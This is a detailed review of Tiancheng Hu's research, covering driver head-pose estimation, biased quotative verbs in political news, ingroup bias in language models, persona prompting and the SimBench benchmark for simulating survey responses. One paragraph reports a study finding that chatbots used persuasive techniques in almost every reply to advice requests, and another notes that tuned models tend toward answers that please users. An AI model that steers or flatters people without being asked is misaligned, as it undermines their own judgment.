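# Tiancheng Hu: career and research on the social behavior of language models

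## Education and early research, 2016–2023

Tiancheng Hu is a doctoral researcher at the University of Cambridge, supervised by Nigel Collier of its Language Technology Lab. He works in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He studies large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word and so can write and answer questions. He is mainly interested in how closely their behavior resembles that of people. Much of this work belongs to computational social science, which studies society by using computers to analyze data such as news, posts and surveys.

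Hu began his PhD in 2022, and his 2024 CV gives December 2026 as the expected finish. No public thesis had turned up by early December 2026. The latest dated evidence of his position is limited to a Cambridge affiliation and a login on April 1, 2026, both shown on his page on the university's seminar site, Talks.cam's *Tiancheng Hu*. The department's own profile, University of Cambridge's *Tiancheng Hu*, still lists him as a second-year PhD student, so it is about two years out of date.

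Several computer scientists share Hu's name, so checking the co-authors helps identify his papers. The dblp bibliography page *Tiancheng Hu* includes someone else's 2023 paper on finding duplicated program code. Another Tiancheng Hu, at Peking University, works on sharing graphics processors between AI programs.

### From drivers' heads to newspaper sentences

Hu entered the University of Texas at Dallas in 2016 on a four-year scholarship and received a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering in May 2020. He first encountered machine learning in the second half of the degree and worked on modeling where drivers look, with the aim of reducing accidents caused by distraction, according to his biography (*Tiancheng Hu*) at Gates Cambridge, the scholarship program that later funded his doctorate.

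Hu worked with his adviser, Carlos Busso, on using a camera to determine which way a driver's head is turned. Ordinary cameras work poorly for this because the sunlight changes, hands cover the face, and drivers turn far to the side at the moments that matter. In *Robust Driver Head Pose Estimation in Naturalistic Conditions from Point-Cloud Data*, Hu, Jha and Busso (2020) instead used a time-of-flight camera, which sends out infrared light and calculates distance from how long the light takes to return. The output is a point cloud, a list of positions in three-dimensional space. Earlier systems usually flattened such data into an image, but Hu's neural network processed the points directly. It picked out widely spaced anchor points, grouped the neighbors around each one, summarized each group, and repeated this five times until a single summary of the whole head remained. From that summary,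 it produced six numbers that specify the head's rotation.

To get the true angles, the researchers had drivers wear a helmet with 23 printed markers on the back and filmed it from behind. They recorded 22 people for almost 18 hours, trained the network on 14 of them and tested it on four others. Under most conditions it made smaller errors than two leading systems for ordinary cameras, and it produced estimates at extreme angles where those systems produced none. Four test drivers is a small sample, and most of the 22 participants were students at the university. The comparison also changed both the camera and the algorithm, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the network.

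A follow-up paper, *Temporal Head Pose Estimation From Point Cloud in Naturalistic Driving Conditions* (Hu, Jha and Busso, 2022), added a component that uses the frames before and after each moment, over a window of about 2.84 seconds, because heads move continuously. The network with this component was consistently more accurate than the same kind of network without it, and gave smoother tracks. Its average errors were 5.63 degrees or less on all three axes of rotation. *The Multimodal Driver Monitoring Database* (Jha, Marzban and colleagues, 2020), which Hu co-wrote with five others, describes the underlying recordings.

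He then moved to ETH Zürich, where he became more interested in language while studying for a master's degree in electrical engineering and information technology, which he finished in September 2022. His first work in the area was for a 2021 workshop on extracting political events from text. He and Niklas Stoehr entered a shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same problem with the same data, in this case deciding whether a sentence in a news report describes a protest. He was also one of many co-authors on a related task about finding Black Lives Matter events in the United States. In 2022 he joined Fiona Anting Tan and eight others on the Causal News Corpus, a collection of news sentences about events in which annotators marked where the text presents one thing as the cause of another, such as unpaid wages leading to a strike. Such work lets social scientists record unrest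 and its reported causes without reading every newspaper themselves.

### Quotatives and objectivity in political news

After studying what newspapers report, Hu wrote his master's thesis on their wording. He wrote it at the Data Science Lab of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, under Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Andreas Spitz and Robert West. *Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News* (Hu, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) came out of the thesis and appeared at the International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media in June 2023.

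A quotative is the word that introduces a quotation. "Said" conveys little about the speaker's manner or motives, whereas "boasted" conveys the reporter's judgment, as when a journalist used it to introduce a congressman's remark that New York was not afraid of terrorists. Textbooks and the guidelines of the Associated Press and Reuters recommend the plain verbs. Departures from this rule are convenient to measure because the profession wrote the rule itself and a computer can count them. There is some evidence that readers notice the difference. Hu and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Cole and Shaw in which people rated stories with stronger verbs as more exciting and less objective, and the speakers as more rash.

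The team drew its data from Quotebank, a corpus of 235 million unique quotations from 196 million English-language news articles. They began with 19.2 million quotes by U.S. politicians from May 2013 to April 2020, the period in which Quotebank matches quotes to speakers most reliably. They dropped titles and sentence fragments, quotes without an introducing verb, and outlets that were not American or had no rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places news outlets on a left-to-right scale. This left 6.7 million quotes by 14,031 politicians in 989 outlets.

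They found the verb in each case using dependency parsing, which works out which words in a sentence depend on which others and normally puts the main verb at the center. They then sorted the common verbs by hand into 32 objective and 152 nonobjective ones, with advice from a professional journalist. When they checked random samples from each year, the software had found the right verb in 95 to 98 percent of the objective cases and 83 to 92 percent of the nonobjective ones. It was less accurate at identifying the speaker, at 86 percent in a sample of 100.

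I would argue that the main weakness is how the words are sorted, more than the software. The nonobjective list includes "gloat" and "sneer", but also "comment", "confirm" and "acknowledge", and all count equally. A rising score could mean more editorializing or just more varied prose.

For the trend over time, the paper fits a model to every quote. In simplified notation it is:

$$y = A_{\text{outlet}} + C_{\text{category}} + \beta_{\text{category}} \times t + e$$

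Here *y* is 1 if the verb is nonobjective and 0 if it is objective, *A* is a baseline for the individual outlet, *C* is a baseline for its political category, *t* is time since May 2013, and *e* is the error. The quantity of interest is β, the rate at which nonobjective verbs become more or less common in each category. Because every outlet has its own baseline, a change in the mix of outlets should not by itself produce a trend. Similar models compare how outlets introduce politicians of the two parties. The table gives the main estimates in percentage points. In the two right-hand columns, positive numbers mean more nonobjective verbs for Republicans than for Democrats.

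| Outlet category | Yearly change in nonobjective verbs | Party gap | Yearly change in party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.12 (not significant) | 1.89 | 0.50 |
| Left-center | 0.06 | 1.09 | 0.33 |
| Least biased | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Right-center | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Right | 0.01 (not significant) | −1.75 | −0.17 (not significant) |

Strongly partisan outlets used the most nonobjective verbs throughout, but the significant increases were all in the center. Among the least biased outlets, the share of nonobjective verbs rose by about 20 percent over the seven years. That is under 0.6 percentage points, from a starting share of around 3 percent, so a regular reader would hardly have noticed. The share of "say" fell by about ten points between the first and last twelve months of the data, but other verbs on the objective list made up most of the difference. "Tweet" gained more than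 four points, and together with "tell", "write", "add", "respond" and "continue" it accounts for about nine of the ten.

The party gap is larger. Left-wing outlets used nonobjective verbs nearly two points more often for Republicans, and right-wing outlets did much the same for Democrats. This may be because the two sides pick different quotes, some of which suit a stronger verb. To test this, the team looked only at the roughly one million quotes that both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets had carried. Left-leaning outlets still showed a gap of about 0.7 points, so the choice of quotes can't fully explain theirs. The gap disappeared among right-leaning outlets, but this test combined right-wing outlets with right-center ones, whose gaps run in opposite directions and may cancel out.

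Donald Trump was the speaker of almost 16 percent of the quotes. When Hu and colleagues removed him and reran the analysis, the overall increase in nonobjective verbs was no longer significant, but the party gap remained in every category except left-center. The paper gives this result too little weight, since much of the general decline described in its title may be due to how reporters introduced Trump's quotes. The finding that outlets treat the two parties differently is more robust. Hu and colleagues also note that the number of quotes in the corpus does not reflect how many people read an outlet, so the figures describe published text rather than the news an average American sees.

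### Cambridge and the turn to language models

Hu began a PhD in Computation, Cognition and Language at Cambridge in October 2022 on a Gates Cambridge Scholarship, which covers the full cost of the doctorate. Apple (2025) lists him under "Human Centered AI" among that year's 21 Apple Scholars in AIML worldwide. Universities nominate doctoral students for the fellowship, which provides funding, mentoring by Apple researchers and the chance of an internship. Hu has also been a visiting student with MilaNLP, the language-processing group at Bocconi University in Milan.

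The Language Technology Lab works on how computers process and produce language, and its current papers are largely about when to trust an LLM. The ACL Anthology's author page *Tiancheng Hu* lists papers he wrote with Collier, Anna Korhonen and Ivan Vulić on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy across more than 100 languages, and on when an AI agent should stop and ask its user a question. Another of Collier's students works on conversational AI and on generating text that draws on stored knowledge, according to the University of Cambridge's page *Chang Shu*. In Hu's first project on LLMs at the lab, posted in October 2023, he and his co-authors examined whether the models share the human habit of favoring "us" over "them".

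That project and most of what followed depend on how developers build an LLM. The first stage produces a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since either could come next in a real document. Instruction tuning then trains the model to follow requests and give the kind of answers people prefer. All the familiar chatbots have had this training, but it has a drawback. In an October 2025 post, Hu (2025) described a choice between "a well-calibrated base model or a capable but unreliable instruct model". A well-calibrated model is one whose confidence matches how often it is right.

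The other recurring idea in his research is LLM simulation, the use of a model to predict how individuals or groups would answer or act. It appeals to researchers mostly because it is cheaper than recruiting people. Jacy Anthis, a visiting scholar at Stanford, told Stanford University (2025) that research on human subjects "can be time-consuming, expensive, and hard to replicate", whereas simulated subjects let a researcher try out a study, or estimate how many participants it needs, before recruiting anyone. Some results are encouraging. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, reports that in a *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, models such as GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well.

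A common way to simulate people with a language model is persona prompting, in which the researcher describes a person, for instance a retired teacher of 68 who votes conservative and reads a local paper, and asks the model to answer as that person. Whether a few such facts are enough to predict anyone's answer is an empirical question, and role-play may be the wrong request. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) recommends asking the model to predict, as an expert would, what such a person would answer. It also recommends reducing the influence of instruction tuning, because tuned models tend toward answers that please the user. The paper warns that a simulation can look accurate while working in unhumanlike ways, and that it may fail on situations unlike those in the model's training data, which are often the ones social scientists most want to learn about.

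## Group bias, convincing arguments and simulated personas, 2023–2024

### "We are" and "They are"

Hu led the study of "us" and "them" jointly with Yara Kyrychenko, a psychology student who had also come to Cambridge on a Gates scholarship in 2022. In *Are AI models as divided as we are?*, Hu and Kyrychenko (2024) trace the idea to 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and OpenAI launched ChatGPT. They collected and analyzed the data and led the writing. Collier helped shape the study, as did Steve Rathje of New York University's psychology department and Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek of Cambridge's. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* first appeared as a preprint (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023). The final version, published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024, covers 77 models, up from 56 (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024).

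The study starts from social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in the 1970s. It holds that when people have a group membership in mind, they tend to favor that group and to distrust or dislike outsiders. Even a trivial distinction can be enough. In one classic experiment, people discriminated based on whether they preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky. The effect appears even when nobody stands to gain anything, according to a summary of this research in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Psychologists distinguish ingroup solidarity, a tendency to speak more positively of "us" than of "them", from outgroup hostility, a tendency to speak more negatively of "them" than of "us", because a person can show a lot of one and little of the other.

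Earlier research on bias in language models mostly studied one group at a time, such as women or Muslims. Hu and colleagues wanted to measure bias between "us" and "them" in general, so they had each model complete sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". They discarded sentences that were very short or repeated others, which made up 40 to 70 percent of the output, and continued until they had 1,000 sentences with each opening. A sentiment classifier trained on tweets then labeled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

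For each model they fitted two logistic regressions, which estimate how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other factors. For solidarity the outcome is whether a sentence is positive:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1 \times \text{ingroup} + \beta_2 \times \text{variety} + \beta_3 \times \text{length}$$

Here *p* is the probability of a positive label, "ingroup" is 1 for "We are" and 0 for "They are", and the last two terms adjust for the sentence's variety of words and length. The regression for hostility has the same form, with negative labels as the outcome and "They are" coded as 1. The odds ratio, *e* raised to the power β₁, measures bias, and a value of 1 means there is none.

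The table gives the pooled results of the three studies in the journal version, as percentage increases in odds.

| Source of the sentences | Positive: "we" compared with "they" | Negative: "they" compared with "we" |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models given only the two words | 93% | 115% |
| Human web text | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 86% | 83% |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 361% | 550% |
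| Models in real chats | 80% | 57% |
| Users in real chats | 86% | 158% |

Hu and colleagues describe these odds ratios in phrases such as "93% more likely" to be positive, which are easy to misread because the percentage is an increase in odds, not probability. Suppose 40 percent of "they" sentences are positive, which makes the odds 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of 1.29, so about 56 percent of "we" sentences are positive. If the probability itself were 93 percent higher, the figure would be 77 percent. The bias in this example is still substantial, but far from a doubling of the probability.

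### How humanlike is the bias?

Of the 56 models, all but four showed ingroup solidarity and all but six showed outgroup hostility. Larger models did not show more solidarity and showed only very slightly more hostility. The human baseline comes from sentences with the same openings in four large collections of web text, of the kind developers use for training. Solidarity scores were statistically indistinguishable from the human average for 44 models, and hostility scores were for 42.

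This test is lenient because the margins of error are fairly wide with 2,000 sentences per model, and failing to find a difference doesn't establish that two things are equal. The pooled figure for hostility is well above the human one (115 against 70 percent), probably in part because a few models have extreme scores. In their account for general readers, Hu and Kyrychenko give "about 70%" for the base models, but that is the human figure.

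Many chat models respond to a bare "We are" with the same few sentences, so the researchers gave chat models a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a new sentence with the required opening. These models were generally less biased, with odds ratios mostly below 2, and some showed no significant bias. Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on human feedback could help reduce the bias.

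That may well be right, but the change of prompt makes the comparison less reliable. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, Jurassic-2 scored lower on both measures with the longer prompt, while Google's text-bison scored higher on both. A better-controlled comparison used the bare prompt for three families of models with and without instruction tuning. The tuned models showed significantly less hostility, but not significantly less solidarity.

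The second study tested whether the bias comes from the training text. Training a large model from scratch on unbiased text would have cost too much, so the team further trained small existing models on tweets by U.S. Republicans and Democrats. Both biases rose in every model, and hostility rose more. A small GPT-2 model trained on Republican tweets completed one sentence as "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America". The paper describes the models as "roughly five times more hostile" afterward, although dividing the pooled odds ratios (6.50 by 1.83) gives about 3.6.

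They then retrained the smallest GPT-2 on filtered versions of the tweets. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences or half of the negative "they" sentences had little effect. Removing all of either kind had a larger effect, and removing all of both brought the biases down to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it. This is good evidence that training text can drive the score, but weaker evidence that filtering is a practical remedy, since the researchers removed exactly the kind of sentence they were about to count, and did so in a model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is tiny by 2024 standards. They also suggest that showing people fewer such posts might reduce polarization, if models can stand in for social media users. Hu's own work on personas gives reasons to doubt that models can.

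For the third study they collected 25,395 sentences with the two openings from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of conversations with chatbots. Users and models showed similar solidarity, but users showed much more hostility. The user figure is hard to interpret because people paste emails, news and fiction into chatbots, so a sentence in a user's message may not express the user's own view. The models' sentences may likewise come from stories or letters that someone asked for.

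### Limits and replications

The same worry applies to the whole method, because sentiment is a loose proxy for group bias. In the paper's own examples, "We are a group of talented young people" counts toward solidarity but sounds like a company's website, and "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience" counts as negative but is a customer service apology. Some of the gap between "we" and "they" may arise because organizations promote themselves in the first person. That would also explain the gap in human web text without any group loyalty. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the probe simplifies a complex phenomenon and that they tested only English. They repeated the analysis with ten other ways of scoring sentiment and with other openings, such as "We believe" and "They believe", and got broadly similar results. Those checks address errors in the classifier, but not whether a positive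 "we" sentence expresses solidarity with a group.

The journal published the research with a commentary, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, in which Savcisens (2025) attributes the prejudices to biased training data and warns against assuming that LLMs are objective. The "as if" in the title is important because a model can reproduce the way people write about groups without belonging to one.

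Later replications have been more consistent on the direction of the effect than on its size. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to Mandarin and collected 297,600 responses from ten models. Nearly all the models showed both biases, but many of the odds ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2, far smaller than the pooled English ones. Instruction-tuned models again tended to have smaller gaps in sentiment, but they still tended to produce slightly more toxic text about "them", as measured by a program that scores how rude or disrespectful a comment is.

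The finding that users are more hostile than chatbots may not generalize. In Chinese conversations from WildChat, Liu and colleagues found no significant bias in the users' sentences, while the models' odds ratios were about twice as high. They call this analysis exploratory.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, looked for the bias inside four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. They ran each model on a prompt about a group and on an altered version, for example with the group's name replaced by "abc". They estimated how much the bias score would change if a given internal connection carried the signal from the altered prompt. A few connections, mainly in the middle and later layers, had the largest effect. Overriding these lowered the bias score more than overriding random connections did, but it also substantially worsened the models' grammar judgments,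 common sense and text prediction. Further training also changed which connections were important. So there is probably no separate "us and them" component that an engineer could remove, which makes the choice of training data and later tuning more important.

Many of the models tested in the 2024 paper are now several generations old, and neither follow-up covers the leading chatbots of 2026. The general pattern in base models looks solid to me, but the size of the bias in current chatbots is much less certain.

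### Recognizing a convincing argument

While the social identity study was under review, Hu worked with his former EPFL supervisors on whether models can tell which arguments will persuade people. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) lists him third of four authors, after Paula Rescala and Manoel Horta Ribeiro. The team was concerned about tailor-made propaganda. Testing whether a model can recognize persuasive text takes only a dataset, whereas testing whether it can write such text takes a slow and expensive experiment on people for every new model.

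Theirs came from debate.org, a defunct website where users argued for and against propositions and other users voted. Voters recorded who had argued better and which side they agreed with before and after the debate, and many had filled in a profile with their age, party, religion and so on. Rescala and colleagues wrote clear propositions for 833 political debates and gave four models three tasks:

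- Judge which side made the more convincing arguments.
- Predict a voter's position before the debate from the voter's profile.
- Predict the voter's position after the debate from the profile and the text of the debate.

Every question had three possible answers (pro, con or tie), so random guessing would be right a third of the time. For the two prediction tasks, they used only debates on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, and they paid crowdworkers to answer the same questions. They also tried "stacking", training a simple statistical model to combine the answers of all four LLMs.

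| Task | GPT-4 | Stacked LLMs | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better arguments | 60.5% | 61.9% | 60.7% (individual voters) |
| Position before the debate | 42.8% | 45.9% | 39.3% (crowdworkers) |
| Position after the debate | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.9% (crowdworkers) |

The headline result is that LLMs do about as well as people. This is true, but people did badly. On the prediction tasks everyone was only somewhat better than chance. GPT-4 was clearly the best at judging arguments, whereas Llama 2 scored 25 percent, worse than guessing. The stacked system beat the crowdworkers significantly, but it had learned from other voters' actual answers and the crowdworkers hadn't, so this isn't quite a fair fight. A conventional machine-learning model, trained on the voters' traits and their positions on other issues, did better still at predicting positions before the debate, at about 55 percent.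 (The paper's text gives 58 percent, its table of results 55.)

Recognizing convincing arguments is only indirect evidence of an ability to persuade, and the study did not test whether anything a model wrote changed people's minds. On the third task, a model could also score well without understanding the arguments, because the best predictor of someone's position after a debate on abortion is presumably their position before it. The results are consistent with this, since GPT-4's score rose by less than two points when it read the debate.

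Rescala and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment by Salvi and others, including Horta Ribeiro and West, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates than crowdworkers when it had personal information about its opponent. By 2026 some researchers had moved on to persuasion that no one asks for. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday requests for advice to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies, compared with 63.4 percent of the human replies they took from Reddit. Their definition is broad, since it includes logical arguments and encouragement, and another LLM did the labeling. The result doesn't measure how often the techniques succeed.

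### Does a persona help?

Rescala and colleagues considered one explanation for the low scores: profiles of this kind may not predict much. They took the idea from *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024), a paper for that year's main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In it, Hu and Collier examine how much these facts about a person tell you, a question that people using persona prompting had mostly skipped.

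The data were ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts, for example for toxicity, politeness or irony. Raters disagree on such questions. Hu and Collier used a mixed-effects regression to divide up the reasons, in simplified form:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{persona} + u_{\text{text}} + e$$

"Persona" stands for everything known about the rater, such as age, gender and sometimes attitudes or habits. The term *u* gives each text its own baseline, because some tweets are nastier than others no matter who reads them, and *e* is the remaining variation. The calculation gives the share of the total variation that persona explains.

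Persona explained little of the variation in the ratings, 10.6 percent at most. The paper's text gives 1.4 percent as the minimum, but its table includes one dataset at 0.5. The texts being rated usually explained far more, and between a quarter and 70 percent of the variation remained unexplained. When Hu and Collier ran a similar regression on votes in the 2012 U.S. presidential election, persona explained 72 percent. Part of this difference comes from the data, since the election survey asked about attitudes and behavior while most of the rating datasets had only basic demographics. But the dataset with the 10.6 percent figure also covered demographics, attitudes and behavior, and the rest of the difference arises because American voting is unusually predictable.

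They next asked six LLMs to predict 600 ratings from each of four datasets, with and without a description of the rater. The gains were small and uneven. In the irony dataset, persona could explain about 9 percent of the variation, and adding it to the prompt raised the share the models explained by one percentage point on average. In one dataset, predictions of toxicity moved 0.22 points closer to the real ratings on a five-point scale, but got no better at explaining who gave which rating. GPT-4 often did slightly worse with the persona. The base version of Llama 2 improved the most, from explaining 17 percent of the variation to 40 percent, but persona could account for only 3 percent in that dataset, so most of that gain can't have come from information about the rater.

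Personas improved the model's predictions most when people disagreed often but only slightly. Hu and Collier used response entropy to measure how often people disagreed. It is low when most people give the same answer and high when the answers are evenly spread. Ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 have high entropy but lie close together, and a persona can shift a prediction from 2 to 3. Ratings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are farther apart, so the model would sometimes have to move its prediction from one end of the scale to the other, which it rarely did.

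Hu and Collier took 21 questions from the election survey and two sets of persona facts for each. For all 42 combinations, they calculated how much of the variation in 600 people's answers a linear regression could explain, and how much an LLM's predictions explained. One of the best models, Tulu 2 with 70 billion parameters, explained 81 percent as much of the variation as the regression did. So if the regression explained half of the variation, the model would explain roughly 40 percent. That is impressive because the model had seen none of the answers, while the regression had been fitted to them. But when the regression explained less than a tenth of the variation, the LLM often explained almost none, and most of the rating datasets fall in that range.

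They recommend running the regression before running a large simulation, and checking simulated answers against real ones. Both steps need human data, which many people use simulations to avoid collecting. They also had little data from outside the United States and did not search extensively for better prompts, although rewording and reordering the persona made little difference.

The conventional model scored 55 percent on the debate data, so voters' traits and opinions held useful information that the LLMs failed to extract. Weak personas are therefore not the only problem. The paper is consistent with the research in which GPT-4 predicted the results of social science experiments, because predicting an experiment's average effect differs from predicting one person's answer, and errors about individuals can cancel out. In SimBench, a benchmark for simulations, Hu later studied how well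 models predict whole groups.

In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that changing one trait in a persona, such as appetite for risk, often changed unrelated choices, such as the color of a phone case. Even when the prompt stated that the person had no color preference, the choices shifted noticeably in 38 to 76 percent of test scenarios, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference almost eliminated the problem, but real people often have no definite preference. For a researcher, this may be worse than a persona that does nothing, because the researcher sees an effect and can attribute it to the wrong cause. In one simulated investment choice, irrelevant color labels on the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk appetite by 25.5 percentage points.

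## Simulating populations and the limits of personalization, 2024–2026

After studying individuals in his persona research, Hu turned to whole groups in his next large project. He did part of the work while visiting Dirk Hovy's group at Bocconi in Milan, probably in the academic year 2024–25, since he calls himself a third-year PhD student in his biography on the group's website. Joachim Baumann and Paul Röttger also worked on the project while at Bocconi, and the other co-authors were Lorenzo Lupo, Hovy and Collier.

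Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) introduced *SimBench*, a benchmark, or standard test, for comparing models. They argued that earlier evidence on LLM simulation was hard to combine because most studies had tested a few models on one narrow task and scored them in their own way. They posted the paper in October 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

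### Twenty datasets, one score

The 20 datasets cover people in more than 130 countries. Several are opinion surveys, such as Afrobarometer and the European Social Survey. In others, people choose between two gambling machines, decide whom a runaway boxcar should hit, rate how funny a joke is, or answer general-knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues turned every item into a multiple-choice question and calculated the share of people who picked each option. The model must predict those shares from the question and a short description of the group.

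Pairing every question with every group gives almost 11 million targets, far too many to run, so the team made two smaller test sets. SimBenchPop has 7,167 cases from all 20 datasets and covers each dataset's participants as a whole. SimBenchGrouped has 6,343 cases from five large surveys, and each case covers one group within the population, such as people aged 30 to 49. For this set, the team picked questions on which such groups differ a lot.

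The score starts from total variation distance (TVD), which is the share of answers a prediction puts in the wrong place. With two options, it is simply the gap between the predicted and the real percentage. The paper's first formula compares the model's error with that of an even guess:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

*P* is how people answered, *Q* is the model's prediction and *U* gives every option the same share. Suppose people split 70/30. A 50/50 guess is off by 20 points. A model that predicts 60/40 is off by 10, half as much, and scores 50. A prediction of 90/10 is off by 20 and scores 0. An overconfident prediction of 100/0 is off by 30 and scores −50, even though it gets the majority right.

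The formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the denominator is then zero. For the reported scores, Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average error of an even guess across the whole dataset. An even guess then scores 0 on average, but higher on questions that divide people and lower on questions where they agree.

### What 45 models could do

| Model | Type | SimBench score |
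|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tuned | 40.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Tuned | 34.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Tuned | 34.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Tuned | 28.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Tuned | 16.56 |
| OLMo 2 32B (best base model) | Base | 15.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned | −0.15 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Tuned | −21.36 |

Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which is worse than an even guess. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, misplaced about 19 percent of answers on average, compared with 35 percent for an even guess. Hu and colleagues say its predictions are closer to an even split than to the human answers, but this doesn't follow from the score. In the example above, a prediction of 82/18 would score 40 but is much closer to the human split of 70/30 than to 50/50.

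Larger models generally did better. The tuned Llama 3.1 models gained roughly five points each time their size doubled. The paper reports the same trend for base models, but the evidence there is weaker. The Llama 3.1 base model scored 4.12 at 8 billion parameters and 1.21 at 70 billion, and the largest Gemma 3 base model did slightly worse than the second largest.

Extra reasoning made little difference. Claude scored 39.46 when it could reason before answering, slightly less than it scored without reasoning, while OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with more reasoning effort. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by about 1.5 points. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that careful deliberation is a poor match for the quick, rule-of-thumb way people answer such questions.

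Models were best at ordinary survey questions and worse at choices, such as the gambles and the moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than a guess that gave every answer equal weight when the questions were about conspiracy beliefs, jokes, or how manipulative people are. This is probably because developers train chatbots away from some of these attitudes, though that does little to explain the results on jokes.

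Scores were also lower for specific groups than for the general population on the same question. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are or how often they practice (9.91 points), followed by political leaning (4.97) and religious affiliation (4.83). It was only 1.24 for gender and 1.50 for age. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drops should be smaller on a typical survey.

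### Consensus and disagreement

Hu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of 13 models and sorted the questions by response entropy, the measure of disagreement from the persona paper, here on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divisive questions. The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942. That figure appears to describe averages over groups of similar questions, so entropy predicts the gain on any single question much less accurately.

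They explain this by what each stage of training rewards. Both stages involve a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

In the first stage, *p* is real text and *q* is the model. If half of all writers say A and half say B, a model that always says A gets an infinite penalty because it gives B zero probability. Base models therefore learn to cover everything people write. The common form of tuning with human feedback swaps the two distributions, so the penalty for always saying A is only log 2, about 0.69. The model can then settle on one popular answer and drop the others. This suits a chatbot, whose user wants one good answer, but a pollster needs the whole distribution of answers.

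Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to examine why the best simulators are all tuned models. This pair of regressions estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the entropy of the models' predictions. Tuning lowered entropy by 0.11, and each unit of entropy was associated with 15.60 more points, so the indirect effect was −1.74 points (the small discrepancy is due to rounding). The remaining direct effect was +6.46 points, probably because tuned models interpret the request better, for a total gain of 4.72 points.

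Two features of the test make these numbers harder to interpret. First, the team read base models' predictions from the probabilities they gave to the answer letters, but asked tuned models to write out percentages, because tuned models did far worse when the team used their probabilities. The measured "effect of tuning" therefore includes a change in how the researchers asked. Second, a model that knew nothing and always guessed evenly would score well on divisive questions and badly on consensus ones, so some of the base models' apparent skill may come from near-even guesses rather than knowledge. However, the tuned models' errors grew as people disagreed more, and neither feature of the test easily explains that.

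### Later evidence and criticism

SimBench consists of single multiple-choice questions in English, even for surveys that interviewers conducted in other languages. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show how opinions change over time or how people influence each other. They also infer that simulation depends on broad knowledge, because scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with a mathematics contest. With only eight models, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mathematics correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the difference could easily be chance.

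An even guess is also a weak baseline. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) recommends that benchmarks of this kind include simple statistical models, because a ranking of LLMs can hide that a method without a language model beats them all. It also recommends a human ceiling, the score one sample of people would get if their answers were used to predict another sample's. SimBench's main score includes neither, and some of its data are noisy. The gambling questions, for example, have an average of 17 responses each. If the population were split evenly on one of them, a perfect prediction of that split would still miss the recorded answers by about ten percentage points.

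Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so its score of 40.80 doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do. Other tests give reasons to doubt that progress has been automatic. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares models on 15 social science studies. Three frontier models misjudged the size of experimental effects by 1.25 to 3.90 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.80 for an unadapted Qwen model. In one study, all three gave every simulated participant in a given condition the same answer. The comparison serves to promote Chiron, a specialized model trained on 63 other studies from the same collection, which did better than all of them. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models no description of the respondents and found no consistent link between a model's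 size and how well it matched the population. As in SimBench, reasoning models weren't reliably better.

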